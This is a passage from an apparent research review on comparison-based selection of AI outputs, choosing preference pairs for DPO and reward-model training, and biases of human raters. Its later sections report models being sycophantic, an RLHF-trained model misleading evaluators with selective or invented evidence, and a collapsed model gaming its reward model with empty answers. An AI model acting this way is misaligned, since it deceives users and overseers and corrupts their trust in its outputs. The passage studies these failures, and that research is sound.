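where m is the smallest margin between any two answers. It grows only linearly with K, but two equally good losers are enough to make m zero, and a match between them might never end. Wang and Ding avoid this with a version that limits the length of each match, but the user must know a lower bound on the winner's margins.

### When some comparisons cost more than others

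Gharat and colleagues study the case where each arm i has its own cost cᵢ, and a comparison costs cᵢ + cⱼ. They proved that any algorithm with error probability at most δ has an expected total cost of at least

ln(1/(4δ)) · Σ min (cᵢ + cⱼ) / KL(pᵢⱼ, ½),

where the sum runs over all arms except the winner and the minimum over the opponents j that beat arm i. In other words, each losing arm should face the opponent that provides the most evidence against it per dollar.

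Comparing a weaker arm with the best arm isn't always the cheapest way to eliminate it. In one of their examples, arm 1 beats arm 2 63% of the time and arm 3 65% of the time, and arm 2 beats arm 3 60% of the time. If all arms cost the same, every comparison should include arm 1. If arm 1 costs four times as much as each of the others, it is cheaper to eliminate arm 3 by comparing it with arm 2, and 63% of all comparisons should go to that pair.

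Gharat and colleagues also adapted Track-and-Stop to these costs and proved that it reaches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. In simulations on four sets of Chatbot Arena win rates, all with a Condorcet winner, the total cost of querying the models was 2.4% to 5.9% lower than with a version that ignores costs. When raters judge finished answers, the relevant quantity is reading time, which also adds up over the two answers, so the same formula could apply.

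### An early test with human raters

Yan and colleagues tested dueling bandits directly on human judgments in 2022. They set three requirements for a usable algorithm:

- Near-linear growth: the number of comparisons should grow roughly in proportion to the number of items, because judging every pair is too expensive.
- Tolerance of ties: the algorithm must still work when two items are equally good.
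- Few raters per pair: each repeat of a comparison needs a new person.

The only algorithm they found that met all three was a heuristic by Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, which has no proof. It pairs each item with at least seven random others, with one rater per pair, and drops the items that win fewer than half of their comparisons. It repeats this until nine or fewer items remain, then has raters compare every remaining pair and returns the item with the most wins.

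To compare it with three published algorithms, Yan and colleagues simulated 100 items in a strict order, where the better item of any pair wins 75% of the time. They ran each algorithm 1,000 times with a limit of 1,000 comparisons:

| Algorithm | Runs that found the best item | Comparisons | Most raters needed for any one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MergeDTS | 108 | 1,000 | 31–93 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 124 | 1,000 | 4–24 |
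| Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits | 141 | 1,000 | 2–5 |
| Heuristic | 502 | 599–759 | 2–5 |
| Heuristic with a second final round | 510 | 624–781 | 3–6 |

The heuristic's lead is real but somewhat overstated, because nearly half of its runs returned several items tied for first, and a run counted as a success if the best item was among them. The published algorithms also had too small a budget for their guarantees to mean much. By the rule of two standard errors, confirming a 75% win rate takes 16 comparisons, or about 1,600 for all 99 rivals. The guarantees of MergeDTS and Double Thompson Sampling also concern cumulative regret, which is the wrong objective for labelling. In a second simulation, with two equally good winners and 98 tied losers, the algorithms performed much more similarly, finding at least one of the winners in 64% to 81% of runs.

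Yan and colleagues then used the heuristic on real passages for 50 search questions, with pools of 5 to 130 passages. Each crowdworker's task contained ten real comparisons and three test pairs in which one passage was off topic. The researchers excluded workers who got fewer than 75% of the test pairs right. The total cost was $3,830 for 10,697 usable judgments, or just under 36 cents per label, which is the price used in the earlier examples.

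Of these judgments, 984 came from repeating the final round with new raters. The two rounds shared a best answer on only 22 of the 50 questions. The small number of votes explains much of this disagreement. With nine finalists and one vote per pair, each passage's score rests on eight votes, which gives a standard error of about 0.18. Yan and colleagues merged the two rounds, which left fewer ties, but they did not run a third round to test the merged result.

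Accidental duplicates in the data provided another check. After the experiment, 460 of the 1,570 passages were found to have an exact copy in the same pool. For ten of the questions that went through pruning, the winning passages had copies, 12 in total. Nine of these copies reached the top five, but one was eliminated in the first pruning round even though its text was identical to the winner's.

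### What has followed

Later experiments have mostly used language models or stored votes in place of live raters. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) treats prompts as arms and uses a language model to judge their outputs. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) treats each candidate output as an arm, which is closer to choosing among single answers. It estimates a score for each candidate from the model's own preferences and concentrates comparisons on candidates that could still be the best. Replacing live raters avoids having to find them, but it doesn't show how well the algorithms work with people.

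Deb and colleagues address the repeatability problem in theory. They require that two runs with the same random seed but independent votes select the same pairs in every round with probability at least 1 − ρ. Their algorithms achieve this by rounding the estimated win rates to a random grid that both runs share, so small differences in the votes rarely change a decision. Requiring repeatability increases their bound on cumulative regret, which under strong stochastic transitivity contains a factor of K²/ρ². That factor is 1,600 for K = 4 answers and ρ = 0.1. Their experiments used synthetic and language-model preferences.

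### Why one pair needs many different raters

A 55% win probability for output X over output Y can mean that every rater is nearly undecided, or that 55% of raters firmly prefer X and 45% firmly prefer Y. In the second case, ten raters who each judged the pair 40 times would produce 400 votes but only ten independent opinions, and there is a 26% chance that most of those ten prefer Y.

Yan and colleagues note that better training can reduce assessors' careless errors but not their honest disagreement. If one assessor's verdict counts as final, however, every win probability is 0 or 1, and ordinary sorting is enough.

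Indirect comparisons can reduce the number of raters per pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing X's and Y's results against the same other answers shows which of the two has the higher score. If all the answers are of similar quality, this takes about four times as many comparisons as asking about X and Y directly, because the estimate combines two differences and each gets only half of the votes. The 400 direct comparisons needed for a 55% win rate become 1,600 indirect ones, but if these are spread evenly over 40 other answers, each of the 80 pairs needs only 20 raters.

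Comparing two outputs indirectly, through a third, works only if the model holds. In an example from Deb and colleagues, Y beats Z by a larger margin than X does, so an indirect comparison through Z would favour Y even though most raters prefer X to Y.

### What response times add

A vote shows which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. Response time can provide some of this information, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. The usual explanation is the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology. It describes a decision as a random walk that drifts towards the preferred option at speed v, equal to the difference in value between the options, and ends at one of two boundaries, each at distance b from the start. The chance of choosing the first option is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different scale. The average decision time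 is (b/v) · tanh(bv), or b² if the options are equally good.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applied this model to best-arm identification with a fixed budget of rater time. It estimates the strength of a preference by dividing the average choice, coded as +1 or −1, by the average decision time. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, this method made fewer wrong picks than using choices alone. The improvement came from strong preferences, and response times added little for close pairs.

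Under the formula, response times help most with pairs that already need few votes to separate. At a win rate of 55%, the average decision is only 0.3% faster than for an exact tie, which is too little to be useful. The average decision time falls by 30% between win rates of 95% and 99%, which are hard to distinguish with a few dozen votes.

Response times may be more useful when raters disagree. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider a pool of anonymous raters with different tastes. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer X with v = 1 and 40% prefer Y with v = 2, and that b = 1. X then wins 54% of the votes, but the average preference favours Y, because Y's supporters care twice as much. Votes alone would not reveal this, however many raters took part. But Y's supporters decide in about a third less time. Echenique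 and colleagues proved that votes and times together recover the average preference, even if each rater judges only one pair. The proof assumes that all raters share the same boundary b. Whether to count strength of preference is a choice about what "best" means, like the choice between Condorcet and Borda.

Reading time is a practical obstacle with text. The 2024 work assumes that people always need the same time to take in the options, but a rater may need minutes for two long answers and seconds for two short ones. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, developed an estimator that is less sensitive to errors in estimating this time and tested it on preferences between images. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a sign of preference strength, to train reward models. With crowdworkers, a slow response may only mean that the worker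 was distracted. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and on people's choices between earlier and later rewards, and note that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

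## Is the single best output the right goal when the labels train a model?

A team needs a reliable winner when it chooses one answer to publish or one system to deploy. But developers also collect preference labels to train models, and then nobody uses the winning answer itself. The goal is instead for the trained model to write good answers to new prompts.

Best-arm guarantees cover only the first use, because they concern the answers raters compared. In the running example, the minimum of about 11,500 labels goes almost entirely towards deciding which of two nearly equal answers to one prompt is better. The same number of labels could provide one comparison on each of 11,500 prompts.

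There are two main ways to train a language model on raters' labels. One is to train a *reward model* on raters' choices to predict how highly they would value an answer, then train the language model to write answers with high predicted rewards. The other, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), uses no separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In DPO, an answer's reward is a constant times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its original probability.

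*Best-of-N sampling* combines selection and training. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The reward model was trained on labels for other answers, so no best-arm guarantee applies to its pick. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger N can increase the risk of a bad pick, because the answers are more likely to include one that the reward model overrates.

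### How much one comparison teaches a model

Suppose that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of features, the numbers with which a language model represents the text. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Liu and colleagues give the information that one comparison adds about the weights as

p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ,

where p is the probability that the first answer wins and Δφ is the difference between the two answers' features.

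The first factor is largest for close calls. It is 0.25 at a win rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. The second factor grows with the square of the difference in content, Δφ. Near-copies are always a close call, but they provide almost no information because their Δφ is close to zero. A pair at 50% whose features are 0.1 apart provides 0.0025 units of information, while a pair at 90% whose features are 1 apart provides 0.09, or 36 times as much. The most informative pairs are very different answers that still divide the raters.

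Better knowledge of the rewards doesn't always produce an equally better model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out the connection for DPO. They measure a model by its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the n labelled pairs come from a fixed design D, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by an amount of order

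tr(I · Σ_D†) / n.

The matrix Σ_D measures how well the chosen pairs cover each direction in which answers can differ, and † marks its inverse. The matrix I measures how strongly each direction affects what the model writes. Han and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form, assuming Bradley–Terry labels and a large enough n.

A small example shows why concentrating the labels is risky. Suppose only two independent directions matter, with weights 1 and 0.25 in I, and a share w of the labels goes to the first. The trace is then 1/w + 0.25/(1 − w). It equals 2.5 for an even split and 2.25 for the best split, which gives the first direction two thirds of the labels. With 99% on the first direction, it rises to 26. In the running example, a best-arm algorithm concentrates its labels just as heavily on A and B.

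Han and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations where the answers had similar rewards. Drawing pairs mainly from the answers the starting model already favoured worked poorly, and more labels hardly helped. They also tested their design on Anthropic's public HH dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two answers. They selected half of 160,800 existing pairs to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 rated this model's answers as better than those of a model trained on an arbitrary half.

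### Dueling algorithms as a source of training pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared dueling bandit algorithms with other ways of choosing training pairs. Thirty open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the answers. A language model, Qwen 3 235B, labeled the pairs instead of people. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average counted as preferred.

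The researchers then used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs and measured its mean gain across four benchmarks. They also trained a reward model on each set and tested it on a fifth benchmark, RewardBench 2.

| Rule | How it picks two answers | Mean score, preferred | Mean score, rejected | Gain with DPO | Gain as reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
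| Double Thompson sampling | The top answer in each of two random draws of plausible scores | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The answer with the best worst case, and its most dangerous rival | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | The top answer in one draw and the bottom answer in another | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest plausible win probability | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
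| DeltaQwen | Always Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B, with the larger model's answer as preferred | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The dueling bandit algorithms double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found strong answers but paired them with other strong answers, much as LUCB pairs the leader with its challenger. The two answers in a pair differed by only 0.27 and 0.18 points on average, compared with 2.8 and 2.6 for DRTS and DeltaUCB, which select for large differences. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that a good preferred answer isn't enough if the rejected one is nearly as good, because the model then has little contrast to learn from. Restricting the pool to the 15 largest models also made the results substantially worse, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest did about as well as all 30.

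More than half of the gain from DRTS, DeltaUCB and DeltaQwen came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, but all three also lead without it. Their mean gains on the other three benchmarks are 0.083, 0.067 and 0.077, compared with 0.036 for random pairs and 0.019 and 0.013 for the two dueling algorithms. DRTS overtakes DeltaQwen when AlpacaEval 2 is excluded. The advantage for reward models is less certain. In repeat runs with five random seeds, DRTS and DeltaUCB averaged +0.277 and +0.282 on RewardBench 2, about the same as random pairs.

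A large difference in quality does not fully explain the results either. InfoMax, a dueling algorithm that picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, produced pairs with a mean quality difference of 0.51 points, nearly twice that of double Thompson sampling. Its gain with DPO was only 0.016, perhaps because its preferred answers averaged just 3.67. The training method also matters. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs and double Thompson sampling did very well once the dataset was large.

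Using a language model as the judge may also have put close pairs at a disadvantage. If two answers are 0.2 points apart, the label may reflect a quirk of the judge. Repeating the comparison can't average that out, because the judge ran without randomness and would return the same verdict each time. In a check, this judge agreed with human judgments 62.7% of the time.

### Two kinds of small gap

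*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) also found that DPO gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on 5,000 pairs with large score gaps than on 5,000 pairs with small ones, although the paper argues that close pairs are still useful with a suitable training method. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps.

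These recommendations are compatible because they refer to different gaps. The first is the difference in quality according to an outside scorer. The second is the difference between the rewards that an already trained model assigns to the preferred and rejected answers. If the first gap is large and the second is zero, the model has a lot to learn from the pair. In DPO, the size of the update from a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(u), where u is the model's reward for the preferred answer minus its reward for the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. This factor is 0.5 when u is 0 and about 0.05 when u is 3.

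### The case for close pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the most informative pairs. Their goal is a reward model that correctly predicts the preferred answer in every pair in a pool. They reject finding the single best answer as a goal because a reward model could identify the best of three answers but fail to rank the other two.

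Their greedy algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the reward difference of each pair. Once the interval excludes zero, the preferred answer is known and the pair needs no more labels. For every other pair, the algorithm calculates how far the interval must shrink to exclude zero, which is its half-width minus the size of the estimated difference. It assigns the next label to the pair where this amount is largest.

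Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small reward difference ε and the rest with a difference of 1. A method that reduces uncertainty equally everywhere needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy algorithm needs on the order of d + 1/ε² because, like successive elimination, it soon stops requesting labels for the easy pairs. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

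The rule differs from always labeling the closest pairs, which can work poorly. Zhao and Jun also tested that approach, called *uncertainty sampling*, which always picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference. In a simulation where the 40 hardest of 100 pairs differed in much the same way, it did much worse than every other method, including random sampling, because it used its labels on those 40 pairs and learned little about the other ways pairs differed.

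Zhao and Jun ran a test on real data, using the human choices in Anthropic's HH dataset. "Asking a rater" meant revealing a stored label, and each pair had only one. The greedy algorithm trained a small reward model on top of a frozen language model. Over 50 runs, this reward model predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained with five other selection rules, although uncertainty sampling roughly caught up by the end. Each reward model also picked the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, acting as judges, gave the greedy algorithm's picks higher average scores, but some of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it.

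*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) also found that comparing close pairs worked well. Its preferred method is a variant of the Swiss tournament, a chess format that pairs players with similar scores. Each round pairs the items whose contests are expected to be closest to 50–50. With 100 items, the method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better.

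This was a simulation, with no raters, texts or trained models. Success meant a high correlation between the estimated and true values of all 100 items. Each item had its own unrelated value, so in the information formula every pair has a Δφ of the same length and only p(1 − p) varies, which makes close pairs the most informative by construction. Real answers share features, and two equally good answers may also be nearly identical, with a short Δφ.

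### Random pairs as a baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the candidate answers. It used models with up to 7 billion parameters and labels from reward models and GPT-5 models. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest difference in the model's own rewards, so the study tested large gaps rather than near-ties.

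The active method had no consistent advantage over random pairs, which led to the higher mean win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of model, task and judge. One cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds with random pairs. With human raters, the extra three minutes would matter little, but they would be justified only if the active method saved some labels.

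Differences between the candidates may explain why this seems to conflict with the success of DRTS and DeltaUCB. Those methods chose among answers from thirty models of all sizes, some excellent and some terrible, whereas a single model's answers to the same prompt are more alike. The active method also measured gaps by the model's own rewards. If the judge agrees with the model about a pair with a large gap, the factor 1 − σ(u) is small and the model learns little.

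The active method did help fragile models. On the harmlessness task, random pairs sometimes caused Gemma-2B to collapse, and the active method largely prevented this. By the end of one collapsed run, the model returned only empty answers, yet its win rate according to the reward model had risen above 70%.

### When do close pairs deserve the raters?

None of these five experimental comparisons collected new labels from people:

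| Work | Measure of success | Source of the training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Benchmark scores after training | Language-model judge |
| Oh and colleagues | Win rate and benchmark scores after training | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Zhao and Jun | Correct predictions on pairs | Stored human choices; simulation |
| Han and colleagues | Quality of the trained model | Stored human choices; sentiment classifier; simulation |
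| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Correlation with true values | Simulation |

Assigning raters to close pairs is worthwhile when someone has to choose between those particular answers or systems and the difference is large enough to matter, or when the goal is to rank a fixed pool. For training a reward model, the best pairs to label are those that differ in content and whose outcome the model can't yet predict. Labeling many such pairs once each covers more of the ways answers can differ than labeling one pair hundreds of times.

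Comparing near-identical outputs wastes raters' time when the labels train a model. For DPO with a small budget, the evidence favours pairs with a clear difference in quality, but these may not need human raters. DeltaQwen, which uses no labels and treats the larger model's answer as the better one, had the highest mean gain with DPO. But its pairs trained a poor reward model, so human labels are probably worth more for reward modelling.

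The theoretical case for close pairs also assumes that rater error is purely random. If raters overrate longer answers, as they do with B in the running example, a model trained on many close pairs would learn to write longer answers.

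## What systematic errors do human raters make, and how large are they?

The bias of 0.05 in favour of answer B was an assumption. Whether real raters are that biased depends partly on what their labels should measure. Preferring long answers is an error if the labels should measure correctness, but not if they should measure what readers like.

### What counts as an error?

Four standards are common:

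- Correctness: a program either passes a full set of tests or it doesn't.
- Expert judgment: Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful annotations.
- A considered view: Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters three minutes per question and checked them against the verdicts of several readers who had no time limit.
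- The preferences of a population: the share of all users who would prefer one answer to another.

Under the last standard, the goal is to find what raters prefer. If users like longer answers, then longer answers are better for them, and a researcher who corrects for length overrules their taste. This standard is as reasonable for stories and tone of voice as it was for the cartoon captions.

It is much weaker for factual and safety questions, because someone who likes a confident answer about a drug dose still wants the dose to be right. In the question-answering experiment of Wen and colleagues, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so those who approved a wrong answer failed at what they were trying to do. A workable test is whether raters would keep their verdict after learning the facts. They would usually still like bullet points, but they would no longer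 approve a quotation they knew was fabricated.

### Honest disagreement

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) points out that well-known projects treated all feedback as coming from one person, even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. The paper's model assumes that everyone shares the same values and differs only in expertise, so disagreement comes from mistakes. It leaves differing values to social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences.

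A disagreement rate can't separate these two cases. Two people who each independently pick the better answer about 87% of the time disagree on 23% of pairs, and at 75% they disagree on about 37%. The same rates would appear if nobody made mistakes but 13% or 25% of people firmly held the opposite preference. A low rate doesn't rule out bias either, because raters who are all misled by the same fluently written mistake agree perfectly.

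Differences between groups can still bias the result if the raters don't represent the users. Suppose users come equally from two groups. The first approves of A 80% of the time and B 60%, and the second approves of A 60% of the time and B 76%. The averages across users are 0.70 for A and 0.68 for B, as in the running example. If 80% of the raters come from the second group, the observed means are 0.64 for A and 0.73 for B, so B wins even though no rater has made a mistake.

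Rater pools are often skewed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites work by Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

### Confident wording

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make language models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers themselves annotated 300 examples for each error type.

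Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with the quality scores (0.68), although this could partly be because better answers sound more assertive.

Overall impressions influenced the error reports too. When Hosking and colleagues paired a prompt with an answer to a different one, crowdworkers marked the answer as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Asking a narrower question therefore doesn't fully stop raters' general opinion of an answer from affecting the label.

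*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) limits the finding about tone. In this more recent experiment, the researchers changed only the words that express certainty, such as "might" or "clearly". Each of 800 crowdworkers read one AI-written explanation of a moral verdict, and they reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These shares appear to include explanations without errors, since the average for the flawed ones alone would be about 58%. In the statistical model, confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39%.

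But tone hardly affected whether people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Average agreement on a seven-point scale was 3.70 for hedged, 3.85 for neutral and 3.78 for confident explanations. The effect of tone may therefore depend on the question raters answer. It may also be smaller for moral verdicts, on which people already have opinions, than for facts they don't know.

The type of error made a larger difference than tone. If a worker who reports no error counts as approving the explanation, and if the target is 1 for a sound explanation and 0 for a flawed one, the results of Park and colleagues give these biases:

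| Explanation | Approval | Target | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.845 | 1 | −0.155 |
| Missing step | 0.606 | 0 | +0.606 |
| Invented detail | 0.337 | 0 | +0.337 |
| Contradiction | 0.310 | 0 | +0.310 |

Sound explanations still come first, but their lead over explanations with a missing step shrinks from 1 to 0.24. Approval of two flawed explanations can differ by about 0.30 depending on whether the flaw is a missing step or a contradiction. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, so not every missed omission is a failure of judgment. Omissions were also the most common flaw in six models' unaltered explanations, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of them.

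### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human raters reward it. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the human choice when the others were equal.

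Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The raters also rewarded truthfulness. In a separate test, people tended to prefer a truthful correction to a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake, but they didn't do so reliably.

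*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question with three datasets, using a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user. The table's last column gives the win rate of the more agreeable answer, excluding pairs where both were equally agreeable.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Win rate of the more agreeable answer |
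|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference for agreement is not an error, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. When the user's factual claim was valid, people in both HH and Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 14 to 15 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one.

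The results for invalid claims are more informative about bias. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the same margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreeable answers depends on the raters, the examples and the instructions.

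These margins don't hold other features constant, so the more agreeable answer may sometimes have won because it was clearer or more helpful. The grader matched human labels in about 92% of 398 test cases, so its errors could account for part of any small difference. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites more direct evidence from experiments in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more, and considered them less biased.

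The rater's role matters for best-arm identification. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge replies to their own prompts, so an agreeable answer flatters them. A hired rater who judges replies to someone else's prompt may have no stake in the user's claim, or may disagree with it.

### Persuasive wrong answers

The largest measured effects come from wrong answers that look right. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model training described earlier. In their question-answering task, the model answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which option was correct.

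RLHF left accuracy almost unchanged but made raters more likely to approve wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In a programming task, where ten student evaluators had ten minutes per program, approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

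These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The question-answering task had two options, so both versions picked the same wrong answer and differed only in their arguments. The increase of about 24 points therefore directly measures differential bias between equally wrong answers. According to the evaluators' comments, the trained model defended its choice with selective or invented evidence. Its programs often passed the evaluators' tests, which were simple and few, averaging 2.4 per program in a pilot study.

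In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused the change. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and it learned to sound correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

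This undermines the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people, at least in the one set-up that was rerun. The critique didn't repeat the human study, so it doesn't affect the measurement of the evaluators. In that study, people approved one set of wrong answers much more often than another, and that result holds whatever led the model to write them. A pool of candidate answers could contain a similarly persuasive wrong one by chance.

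### Length, formatting and order

The evidence for a length bias is less direct. Hosking and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues' 2023 study of programming questions, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute the preference partly to ChatGPT's verbose, chatty style. Wen and colleagues mention Singhal and colleagues' 2023 work, in which a model trained on a reward model of Stack Exchange votes learned to write longer, lower-quality answers.

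Neither result isolates the effect of length. ChatGPT's answers also differed from the human ones in tone and content, and the Stack Exchange result could partly reflect a flaw in the reward model. A clean experiment would show one group of raters a short answer and another group a longer answer with the same facts. It would also need to test headings and bullet points separately, since longer answers usually have more of them. The bias of +0.05 for B is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of how much people overrate long answers.

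Researchers can measure position bias by showing the same pair in both orders. If X wins 58% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, raters favour the first position by about four points, and X's win rate without this effect is about 54%. Showing each order equally often turns an average preference for one position into noise. None of the experiments above reports the size of this bias in people, although Hosking and colleagues report a priming effect, in which something annotators saw earlier influences a later judgment.

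### What raters expect

Information about where an answer came from can also change its rating. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 2026) assigned 162 people to one of six language models and showed them a description of that model or of a stronger or weaker one. Before using their assigned model, people who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. The difference was smaller after three tasks but did not disappear.

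The model's actual capability had a significant effect on the quality of what people produced with it, as scored by GPT-5, but the description did not. Changes in people's ratings depended on whether the model had met expectations and how confident people felt working with it, and were unrelated to the quality of what they produced.

Raters scored whole models after a session, so the result applies most directly when each arm is a system. It may also matter for single answers if raters see which model wrote them. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels describing a text's source bias people's judgments of fallacious arguments more than they bias language models' judgments. Hiding the source is one precaution, but Morabito and colleagues note that it works only if raters can't recognise a model by its style.

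### Strain and fatigue

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions can themselves bias raters, an effect they call *rater state bias*. Someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse or self-harm might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Colleagues with the same workload might change in the same way, so adding more of them wouldn't cancel the bias.

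In one model, a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain changes their chance of preferring a given answer by δ. The overall win rate moves by f · δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the win rate moves by three percentage points.

Similarity between raters causes a second problem. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation between labels within a group is ρ, the labels carry as much information as a sample smaller by a factor of

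1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 20.9, so averaging 1,000 raters is only as precise as averaging about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't change the three-point bias. All these values are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

There is good evidence that content moderators and safety labellers have worked under psychological strain, with disturbing material, high quotas and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference rating is limited. It is still a hypothesis that this strain changes which answers raters prefer, and that the change carries over into trained models.

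Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records of individual raters, which companies don't publish. They propose auditing trained models instead, by collecting replies to 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety requests, then measuring features such as how early a reply offers validation and how often replies suggest other help.

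A planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model, to test whether the measurements are reliable. The pilot could not show that strain affects human raters, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the relevant training stage.

A labelling team could run a simpler test by giving raters the same kinds of pairs at the beginning and end of a shift, in random order. This would also detect ordinary fatigue, which none of the studies above measured separately. If tired raters scored all outputs lower by the same amount, this shared bias would cancel. But if they stopped checking facts, the bias would not cancel, because this helps persuasive wrong answers more than plain correct ones.

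### Do surface features matter more in close pairs?

When two answers are almost equally good, it seems plausible that raters would rely more on length, tone or formatting, because they have little else to go on. But none of the human studies above tested this. Freedman and colleagues state that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, but this is a property of their Bradley–Terry type of model, which describes random mistakes that could go in either direction.

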